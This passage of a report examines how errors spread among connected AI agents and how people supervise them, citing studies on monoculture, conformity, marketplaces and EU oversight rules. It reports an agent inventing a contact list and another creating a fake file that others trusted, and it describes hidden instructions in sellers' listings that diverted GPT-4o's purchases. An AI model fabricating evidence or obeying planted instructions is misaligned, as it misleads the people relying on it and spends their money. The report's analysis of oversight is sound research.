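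*Model monoculture*, the use of the same model by many agents, makes agents less effective at catching one another's errors. If five independent fraud detectors each miss one scheme in ten, all five will miss the same scheme about once in 100,000 cases. If they run on the same model and share its weaknesses completely, all five will miss the same one scheme in ten. Staff who see five agents approve a fraudulent payment may be more confident that it is legitimate than if only one had approved it.

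This is an example of *false consensus*, agreement among agents on a wrong answer, which looks like independent confirmation. It can also arise among agents with different models if they see one another's answers and move towards the majority. Jamshidi describes how a claim can gain credibility because agents keep repeating it. An agent that receives it from three neighbours may count three pieces of evidence, even if all three got it from the same source. Even an agent with no tendency to conform is more likely to accept a claim it receives repeatedly. If it has a 30% chance of accepting the claim each time, it has a 66% chance of accepting it after three separate exposures. One remedy that Reid and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study is to have agents answer before they see the others' answers.

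Errors also survive when *no agent checks the result against the original task*. Each agent may compare its work only with the message it received. In the Sydney example, checking the final result against the contractor's own message could have shown that nobody had asked for business class. The check needs to use the original message because a summary may have left out the detail that matters.

*Shared files* let an error spread without messages. In 2025, agents from several developers were working together in the AI Village, a public experiment. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look it up, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and kept searching after people told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues point out that using a mix of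 models did not prevent this. A shared file can reach every agent that opens the folder, including agents that start work weeks later. It also separates a claim from its source, which makes the claim harder to question.

Finally, *many agents acting on one signal at once* can cause harm even if none of them has made a mistake. Suppose thousands of shopping agents compare the prices of a few insurers. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch their customers to it. The insurer raises its price in response to the demand, the agents all switch to the next cheapest insurer, and the cycle starts again. Better fact-checking would not help, because every agent has the correct price. Reid and colleagues compare this with the 2010 Flash Crash in US share prices, to which automated trading contributed.

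### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

A test of a single agent shows how it behaves with the inputs the testers chose. In a multi-agent system, the agent's inputs include other agents' outputs, and its actions change the conditions in which the others work.

The 2025 study by Reid and colleagues illustrates this with a retailer whose forecasting agent expects demand for retro games consoles to rise by 300%. An inventory agent places large orders, assuming that prices will stay the same, while a pricing agent raises prices by 250% to profit from the demand. Customers stop buying, and the retailer is left with warehouses full of consoles. The inventory and pricing agents would each probably pass a test in which the other did nothing. The forecast may have been right at the old price, so the failure came from a combination of actions that nobody had tested.

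*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that the parts of a system can behave well while the whole produces a bad result, or the reverse. In the million-step puzzle, a vote turned fallible answers into a reliable solution. How people connect agents can therefore matter as much as how reliable each agent is.

### How a cascade could become a catastrophe

A cascade that leaves a warehouse full of consoles is expensive but not catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to control something that very many people depend on. Darius and colleagues give the example of a decentralised power grid run by AI, in which a mistake could cause a blackout so widespread that society stops functioning.

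Speed makes such a failure harder to stop. If every error leads to two more and each round takes a minute, more than 2,000 agents will be wrong after ten minutes. An engineer who needs 15 minutes to understand the first alert would be too late to prevent this. Speed matters much less below the threshold, where errors tend to die out before they affect many agents.

Actions that cross organisational boundaries are also hard to undo. When a purchasing agent closes a deal, the seller may ship the goods, set aside stock and hire subcontractors. The buyer can switch off its own agent, but the other companies have already acted. Switching off an agent also doesn't retrieve confidential data it has sent to another organisation. When a failure spreads through many companies, each may see only a minor fault in its own records, so nobody realises early enough that they all need to stop.

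Each part of this argument is plausible, but a catastrophe needs several of them in the same system. The agents must control something vital, the failure must spread or strike widely, and people must be unable to contain it in time. Darius and colleagues identify such risks using scenarios, which can show how a disaster might happen but not how likely it is. The companies that described their practices to Reid and colleagues in 2026 were keeping tight control over their outward-facing agents, which makes this combination less likely for now.

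### How isolation, limits and delays can stop it

The main counterargument is that people can break the chain in many places, and no single measure has to be perfect. If every error leads to two more, blocking slightly more than half of the transmissions brings the reproduction number below 1. If the reproduction number starts at 1.2, blocking slightly more than a sixth is enough.

Reid and colleagues recommend several measures that could limit the spread of an error, though not as a rebuttal of the catastrophe argument. A company can isolate an agent by letting it contact only approved services, and can limit how much it spends or how often it acts. A circuit breaker can pause a market when too many agents do the same thing at once. A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to intervene, and a cooling-off period lets them cancel a deal before the seller acts on it.

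Human approval can stop most serious errors from spreading, even if each reviewer misses many of them. If errors have to pass through five organisations, and a person at each one catches half of the serious ones, only about 3% of those would get through all five. As with any checker, this depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Five reviewers who read the same misleading summary may all approve the same mistake, and reviewers with too little time may approve nearly everything.

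The reply is convincing for errors that one company's agents pass to each other in messages. The company can impose all of these measures itself, and if work passes between agents only once or twice, it has few handoffs to protect.

Circuit breakers are weaker against a flaw in a model that many companies share, because there are no links between the companies to cut. Spending limits would contain the damage at each company, but a thousand agents that each misspend $20,000 would still lose $20 million in total. Circuit breakers between organisations also need an operator with the authority to use them, and in an open environment no such operator exists.

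Waiting for a person's approval is not always safe. A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, so an agent that pauses for approval could cause a blackout. Operators of such systems need a safe automatic fallback as well as a person who can reject the agent's actions.

Even where waiting is safe, it costs money. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that human review reduces a system's speed and scale, which are among the main reasons for using agents. The protection that slow steps provide will therefore depend on whether companies keep them after a year or two without serious trouble, and after a competitor has removed its own.

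## Experiments with groups of connected agents

To calculate how errors spread, researchers need to know how often agents make mistakes, how many of those mistakes later agents correct, and how similar the mistakes are. They have tried to measure all three by giving groups of agents tasks with known answers. Most of the larger experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so it matters whether a failure came from a weak model, which a company can replace, or from how the agents were connected, which a newer model may not fix.

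### Where failures begin

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 runs from seven open-source multi-agent systems. Some of the systems wrote small programs such as chess games, and others solved maths problems or carried out errands across several apps. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 87%, but the rates can't be used to rank them because their tasks differed.

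To find out why, six experts read 150 of the records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of expected failures and kept reading until no new kinds appeared. Three of them then labelled 15 records separately, in batches of five, and rewrote the definitions wherever they disagreed. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. In a comparison with the experts, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

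The study identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. About 44% of the failures were in system design, which includes repeating finished steps and not recognising that a task is complete. About 32% were misalignment between agents, and about 24% were faults in checking the result. An earlier version of the study, based on about 200 records, put misalignment between agents at 37%, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports, so both figures are in circulation.

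About one in three failures was labeled as arising between agents. The largest item in that group, at 13 percentage points, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which can happen with a single agent working alone. Without it, the share falls to about 19%. However, some of the checking faults happened when one agent approved another's bad work, and one could reasonably count those as failures between agents too.

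One recorded failure resembles the Sydney booking. An agent operating a phone app had the username format the app required but did not send it to the supervising agent. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins failed repeatedly. Cemri and colleagues point out that such failures occurred between agents in the same system, which already shared a message format. Protocols such as MCP and A2A would therefore not have prevented them.

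The clearest evidence on models and structure comes from 400 runs in which Cemri and colleagues put two open models into two systems that imitate a software company. Qwen2.5-Coder is a 32-billion-parameter model and CodeLlama a much weaker one with 7 billion. Each combination attempted 100 programming tasks, and o1 counted the runs in which each failure occurred:

| Failure | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
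|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise that the task was complete | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Departed from the task's requirements | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Ignored another agent's input | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |
| Did not check the result, or checked only part of it | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |

Ignoring another agent's input looks mainly like a weakness of the model, since it was far more common with CodeLlama in both systems. At least for Qwen, how often agents failed to recognise the end of a task depended heavily on the system. ChatDev has separate review and testing phases, which may be why Qwen skipped checks less often there than in MetaGPT.

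Changing how the agents are organised can also raise the success rate without a new model. On 32 programming tasks, ChatDev with GPT-4o went from a 25% success rate to 34% when Cemri and colleagues rewrote the agents' roles, and to 41% when they let work go back for revision until a senior agent approved it. The rise from eight tasks to 13 is encouraging, but 32 tasks are too few to give a precise estimate. In a larger test with 200 maths problems and six repetitions, a new arrangement with a dedicated verifier raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 89%. The same arrangement made no statistically significant difference with the older GPT-4, so a structure that helps one model may not help another.

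Some failures in older experiments were cruder, such as formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025), which combines many multi-agent methods in one codebase, examined a system that must list the agents it wants to recruit in a set format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, 57% of the system's failures on a set of maths problems happened because the model got the format wrong and the system never produced an answer. MASLab's developers picked this case because it was an outlier. Better models will probably make such failures rare, so an old failure rate that includes them is a poor guide to how often agents fail today.

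### Whether later agents repair a bad plan

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) traced individual errors through a sequence of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor saw the proposal and gave its own answer, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and school-exam subjects. As planner, Gemini proposed wrong answers to 7% of the exam questions and GPT-4o to 40%.

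Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure, but the method of assigning blame favours that conclusion. If the first answer is wrong and neither of the other two models corrects it, the failure is counted as the planner's, even when the question was so hard that the other two would have failed without seeing the plan.

Two of the eight combinations allow a fairer test because they differ only in the planner. Both used Gemini as executor and critic, but one used Claude as planner and the other used Gemini. On the exam questions, Claude's plans were wrong about six percentage points more often than Gemini's, and the final answers were wrong three points more often. On logic, the gap was nearly seven points for plans and less than two for final answers. On programming, it was three points for plans and less than one point, or a single question, for final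 answers. Roughly a quarter to a half of the additional bad plans therefore led to a wrong final answer after two strong agents had a chance to repair them.

The repair rates that Barrak reports look much worse, at between 1% and 10% depending on the model and role. But these appear to be shares of all questions, including the many on which there was nothing to repair. Comparing the error rate of the plans with that of the final answers gives a better idea:

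| Agents, in order | Questions | Wrong plans | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Exam | 40% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Programming | 11% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Logic | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o in all three roles | Exam | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o in all three roles | Logic | 29% | 29% |

When GPT-4o was the planner, stronger agents corrected most of the mistakes in its plans on two sets of questions and about a third on the other set. These figures combine results from both combinations of models in which GPT-4o was the planner. A group of three copies of GPT-4o made no net progress on logic questions, as one would expect when the agents checking the work tend to miss the same errors as the agent that did it.

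Barrak also reports that a structured handoff raised accuracy by up to 36 percentage points when three Claude agents answered the programming questions. I doubt that the handoff caused the gain. In the structured version, Claude as planner got 96% of those questions right before any handoff, while the same model got only 54% when it answered alone in the baseline test. Something else must have changed, perhaps the instructions or the answer format. The structured version also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took about eight to ten times as long.

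Xie and colleagues estimated a 37% to 92% chance of passing on a false claim, but their test differed from Barrak's. They planted the claim in the instructions of the first agent, which had little reason to doubt it. In systems arranged as a chain, the share of agents repeating the claim rose in steps as one agent after another adopted it. Barrak's planners made their own mistakes and offered them as proposals that later agents could overrule. An error in a company's standing instructions may therefore be much harder to stop than the same error in a colleague's draft.

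Multiple-choice questions also make it easy for later agents to try to correct an error, because each can answer the question afresh. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to forecast the outcome of a prediction market. The later agents did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the system ended with a confident probability. Nobody could look up the right answer at the time, and a reader could not tell from the probability that the evidence behind it was thin. This is only one case, but a forecast is closer than an exam question to the work that companies give agents.

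### When more agents help

Companies usually connect agents in the hope of getting better work, so it is useful to compare a group with a single agent on the same task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, which covered web research, financial analysis, game planning, office work, software repair and work in a computer terminal. They kept tools, instructions and computing budgets the same so that differences would come from the model or the arrangement of the agents.

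The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an *independent* group, agents worked alone and software combined their outputs at the end. In a *centralised* group, a coordinator directed the other agents and checked their work. In a *decentralised* group, agents exchanged messages directly. A *hybrid* group had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

The best arrangement depended on the task. Centralised groups did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, and decentralised groups did 9% better on web research. Every kind of group did worse than a single agent on game planning, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so a 70% drop would reduce a 50% success rate to 15%.

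Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the work can be divided. Agents can each analyze a different part of a company's finances and then combine their findings. In a plan, each step changes what can be done next, so agents have to keep updating one another. They also share a fixed budget, so every message leaves less for the task. Tasks involving many tools had the same problem.

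The fixed budget makes the test fair, but it also puts groups at a disadvantage that companies can avoid by spending more. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that agents consume 15 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and suppliers charge for. A company willing to pay for that might get more from a group than the experiment suggests, but it would need to check whether one agent with the same larger budget would do as well.

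The experiment also found that independent groups amplified errors in the record of a run 17.2 times, and centralised groups 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator in a centralised group, which can catch mistakes before the outputs are combined. Independent groups have no coordinator. The figures support putting a check at the point where work is combined. They are not reproduction numbers, because agents in an independent group never see one another's work and so can't pass errors to each other. Nor do the figures measure how readily one agent accepts another's mistake.

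Adding agents helps less on some tasks as models improve. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower performance, because there was less left to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. This threshold is an average across very different tasks, and the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance. It was better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back. They also report that the ranking of arrangements held for newer AI models outside the original set. So the best arrangement for a task seems to depend on structure and to stay the same as models improve, but the point at which extra agents stop helping will move.

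### Agents that make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

Counting only shared mistakes has an advantage over counting all agreement, because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. But it doesn't show why the models make the same mistakes. The study acknowledges that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models might choose the same one even if their training was unrelated. An error in the answer key would also create apparent shared mistakes, because good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked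 wrong.

Common origins seem to play a part, since models' errors matched more often if they had the same developer or base architecture. The errors of more accurate models also matched more often, even across developers. These models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of shared mistakes can still fall as models improve. But agreement between two of them is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two equally accurate models whose errors are unrelated.

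Even a large and varied group of models can agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, and if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, so on some questions a company that consulted all 37 models would have received the same wrong answer from each.

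The problem persists in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law, which probably appears less in training data than US law. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

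The study attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, which explain why 15 opinions did not produce near-perfect answers. Giving the weakest model the same vote as the strongest must also have lowered the score. A company entering a new field cannot simply choose the best model, because nobody knows which one that is until someone has marked the answers. As remedies, the study proposes better individual models and grounding, which means having the model work from a source such as the text of the law. Grounding changes the structure of the system, and it can help with shared errors because the source does not come from the models.

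### Agents that adopt the majority's answer

Conformity occurs when an agent changes its answer after seeing the other agents' answers. Unlike correlated errors, it requires contact between agents. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tested for conformity using reasoning problems and several patterns of interaction, and found that it could substantially affect a group's performance. The strength of the effect depended on the model, the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. A system's designer chooses the last two. Giving agents more developed personas and having them reflect on their answers showed promise in reducing conformity.

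A simpler way to reduce conformity is to add a dissenter. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), models answered questions after seeing wrong answers from other participants, whom the experimenters controlled. The models conformed less when the experimenters added one more participant who gave a different wrong answer. This effect also appeared on subjective questions, but it was smaller for models that already resisted the majority, such as Mistral and Qwen2. A second method, called question distillation, aims to keep the model's attention on the question itself and also reduced conformity.

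Such tests measure the harm done when agents follow a majority that the experimenters have made wrong. In ordinary work, the majority may be right more often than any one agent. An agent that never changed its answer would ignore that information, so a permanent dissenter could make a good group worse. The result better supports keeping agents' first answers separate and on record, so that a reviewer can see whether they disagreed before the discussion began, than it supports adding a permanent dissenter.

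*Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a case from its forecasting experiments that such a record would reveal. Agents criticised one another's forecasts of a prediction market, and a correct minority view disappeared in the process. Someone who saw only the final forecast could not have known that the group had been divided.

It is unclear whether more capable models conform less. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that they conform more. It reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models kept much of their independence. It attributes this to capable models writing more coherent and persuasive reasons, which make the next model more likely to defer.

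Barrak's results seem to show the opposite, since Claude and Gemini overruled most of GPT-4o's bad exam plans. The two findings are compatible if models overrule weaker partners and defer to equals. Companies that build a whole system on the newest model would then have a harder problem, because their agents would be equals and would defer to each other. The position paper is an argument about system design, though, and high agreement among strong models may partly reflect that they are right more often. A convincing test would give the same models a majority that is right in some cases and wrong in others, and count how often they switch to the right answer and how often to the wrong one.

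### A market of buying and selling agents

All these experiments score answers as right or wrong, but a market can go badly even when every message is accurate and every purchase valid. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Buying agents represent customers who want, for example, crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Selling agents represent the restaurants, answer questions and make offers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran every experiment five times.

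Each purchase is scored as twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, minus what the customer paid. If any required dish or amenity is missing, the score is negative by the amount paid. When the researchers gave each buying agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score for customers. Results were worse when the agents had to search for businesses themselves, though the commercial models still beat an agent that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities.

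When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is partly because every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Buying agents took the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's when hiring contractors, with 60% for the first offer and 13% for the third. They estimate that responding first generally gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But the order of businesses in the search results barely affected the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester who only checked whether one of these agents favoured restaurants at the top of a list would have missed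 the bias, because it appears only when offers arrive one at a time from other agents.

The sellers did nothing wrong by answering quickly, but the buyers are harder to excuse. Their instructions told them to find the lowest price that met the customer's needs, and an agent that buys before the other offers arrive has not done that. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first. The market as a whole would fail later, if sellers learned that a faster reply was worth more than a better meal and spent their money on speed. Bansal and colleagues warn of such a race but did not observe it, because neither the agents nor the market could adapt to earlier sales.

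The marketplace could remove the advantage without better models, for instance by holding all offers for a minute and then releasing them together. The researchers also tested resistance to manipulation, which depended much more on the model. Some restaurants' descriptions contained hidden instructions to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to these instructions and to fake awards and reviews, but the instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments.

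### What short tasks leave out

Barrak's agents finished after three answers, and each customer in the simulated market shopped for only one order. Agents in a company may work for months, filling shared folders and memories, and their supplier may replace the model they run on. A short test can't show whether a false claim fades from such a system or persists in its files, like the invented contact list in the AI Village. Longer use can also expose errors, because customers complain about wrong refunds and accountants find payments that don't match. Experiments without customers or accountants leave out these corrections as well as the slow accumulation of errors, so it is unclear whether their results overstate or understate the risk.

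The experiments also need tasks with a known right answer. Barrak could trace an error to an agent only by comparing each answer with the key, and acknowledges that a working system would need a substitute such as automatic tests. Reid and colleagues (2026) note that agents do best where a program can verify the output quickly, as in software, and struggle in areas such as law or long-term planning, where early errors compound before anyone can judge the result. Experimenters who need an answer key will tend to choose work that is quick to verify. Even in that work, checks can be shallow. One chess program in Cemri and colleagues' collection passed its review because the code compiled, though it had not been tested against the rules of chess and did not work properly.

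A single score can also hide unreliability. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated attempts. An agent that handles an insurance claim correctly in nine out of ten trials may look impressive in an experiment. But an insurer that gives it 1,000 such claims a day will have to correct about 100 of them, and won't be able to tell from the experiment which ones are wrong.

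Some studies examine only failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) classifies the breakdowns in multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to learn how groups fail, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out successful discussions and most real working environments. But a breakdown that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues found faulty checks in both, whereas withheld information appeared almost exclusively in failed runs. A company that wants to use such a list as an early warning needs to know how often each breakdown occurs in both kinds of run, or it will interrupt a lot of work that would have succeeded.

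Longer simulations could fill part of the gap. Bansal and colleagues suggest running their market repeatedly, so that agents and customers can learn from earlier purchases. Sellers could then pay for faster replies, and customers could drop an agent that keeps overpaying. Five runs of a market without memory cannot show whether the first-offer habit would persist through a few months of customer dissatisfaction.

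## Studies of people who supervise agents

Most experiments with connected agents leave people out, but in an ordinary deployment somebody is supposed to notice a wrong booking or refund and stop it. How often they succeed depends on when they see the agent's work, how much of it they see, and how well they can judge it.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, monitor the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or review its work afterwards. Suppose a company puts a travel manager in charge of the agent that booked the contractor's flight to Sydney. If she approves purchases, the software shows her each ticket and waits for her approval before paying. If she monitors, the agent buys tickets while she follows its activity on a screen with a pause button. If she reviews afterwards, she compares a sample of last month's tickets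 with what the travellers asked for.

Approval can stop the first bad ticket, but every traveller has to wait for it. Monitoring avoids the wait but works only if the manager reacts before the agent has paid, and in some real incidents people have reacted too late. A review afterwards can't prevent the first bad ticket, but it can reveal a pattern, for example that every ticket from the wrong city followed a request that didn't name an airport.

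*Meaningful human oversight* is supervision by people who have the time, information, skill and authority to notice a fault and stop it. To approve a ticket, the manager needs a minute or two before payment and must see the contractor's original message as well as the price. She also has to know the company's travel rules and be free to refuse without justifying herself to an impatient sales director. To monitor the agent, she needs a live view of its actions and permission to pause it on suspicion. To review its work afterwards, she needs complete records and the power to cancel tickets and change the agent's instructions. Oversight can fail if even one of these conditions is missing. An experienced manager with plenty of time and full authority still can't catch the mistake if the screen shows only a price and an "approve" button.

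### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into law for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design such systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. They can build the measures in or specify them for the organisation that will use the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

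- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 covers information and the means to intervene in some detail, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may handle. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could provide a clear display, a trained reviewer and a working stop button, and still send that reviewer hundreds of requests an hour. A regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system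 "effectively" at that pace, but Article 14 sets no threshold.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

### How quickly reviewers run out of time

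Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each sends 12 approval requests an hour, for a total of 600. If a proper check takes two minutes, each hour's requests take 20 hours to review, so the company needs 20 reviewers working without breaks. If it has only two, each has 12 seconds per request.

The two reviewers could insist on taking two minutes on each request anyway. They would then check 60 requests an hour while the other 540 waited. After one eight-hour day, the backlog would be 4,320 requests, or nine more days of work for both of them. The company bought the agents to save time, so it would probably pressure the reviewers to go faster.

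*Oversight saturation* occurs when agents produce more decisions than their human reviewers can examine. According to Reid and colleagues, the reviewers then begin to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the knowledge they would need to disagree. The company may not notice until a serious mistake gets through.

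Sorting requests by risk helps a lot. If software approves the 90% of requests that are minor and reversible, 60 an hour remain, which two reviewers can check at two minutes per request. But the reviewers have no spare time for a busy hour, and nobody looks at a dangerous request that the software has classed as routine. Attention is still limited if people monitor agents instead of approving requests. One person monitoring all 50 agents has 72 seconds an hour for each.

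### Experiments on people who judge a machine's output

Reviewers may miss mistakes even when they have enough time. Automation bias can lead someone who approves an agent's actions to accept a wrong recommendation, and someone who monitors an agent to overlook a fault because no alarm went off.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does with an agent's request.

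Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance varies, so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, and did 0.46 better than the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

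One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the contrast well because it used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Automation bias cannot explain why people working with the AI scored 69% on hotel reviews when the AI alone scored 73%, because anyone who accepted all of its answers would also have scored 73%. People must have overruled right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust it. If so, telling supervisors to be more sceptical could make them reject more good work, and requiring their approval may add least on tasks that agents do better than staff,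 where companies are most eager to use agents.

However, accuracy doesn't fully measure a supervisor's value. A reviewer who wrongly blocks four small refunds and stops one fraudulent $2 million transfer has made more wrong decisions than right ones, but has saved the company a lot of money. The experiments also predate most of today's agents and typically asked people to judge separate cases rather than a long series of actions that build on one another.

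These experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. The typical study had a single session with 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback in any experimental condition.

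Feedback seems to matter most when people also see an explanation of the AI's output. People and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people got explanations but no feedback, and about 0.30 better when they got both, though the uncertainty range for the second figure includes a small loss. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues treat the link as a correlation that needs dedicated experiments.

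If the link is causal, many reviewers of agents work under the worse condition. Someone who approves a payment to a supplier may never find out that the invoice was fake, because the accountant who discovers it months later has no reason to tell them. A company could fix this cheaply by reporting outcomes to the people who approved the requests.

### What users of coding agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents in their own work, using records of millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

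Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving actions to monitoring them, and that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

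This is the best available reply to the claim that supervision becomes a formality, and the rise in interruptions is evidence for it. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, and have little need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, they can refuse an action only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if users' attention stayed the same or fell somewhat. Measuring whether people kept as much control as before would require counting new users' refusals as well as their interruptions.

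Many interruptions also have little to do with catching faults. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In another 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as other users, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

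The most experienced users are also unusual. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Users who were disappointed with the agent may have quit long before reaching that number. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

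Among agents that customers built with Anthropic's models, human supervision was less common on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that step-by-step approval is less practical in long tasks, so the drop supports the idea that people move away from approval, though it doesn't show that they monitor instead.

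Approval rates are also hard to interpret, because they don't show whether reviewers refused the right requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, gives an approval rate of 93% for agents' permission requests. This could reflect rubber-stamping, but if seven requests in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%, as would a reviewer who refused seven in 100 at random.

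Agents can make supervision somewhat easier by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Making a specific choice when asked takes less effort than watching for trouble. But this doesn't help when an agent makes a mistake without any sign of doubt, as the agent did when it assumed the contractor was leaving from head office.

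Together, the records make it unlikely that experienced users have stopped paying attention, but they can't show how many harmful actions those users miss. The finding may depend on the setting, since most of these people supervised one coding agent and could run its code before releasing it. Anthropic expects a slower or different shift in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

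### A company that doubled its output

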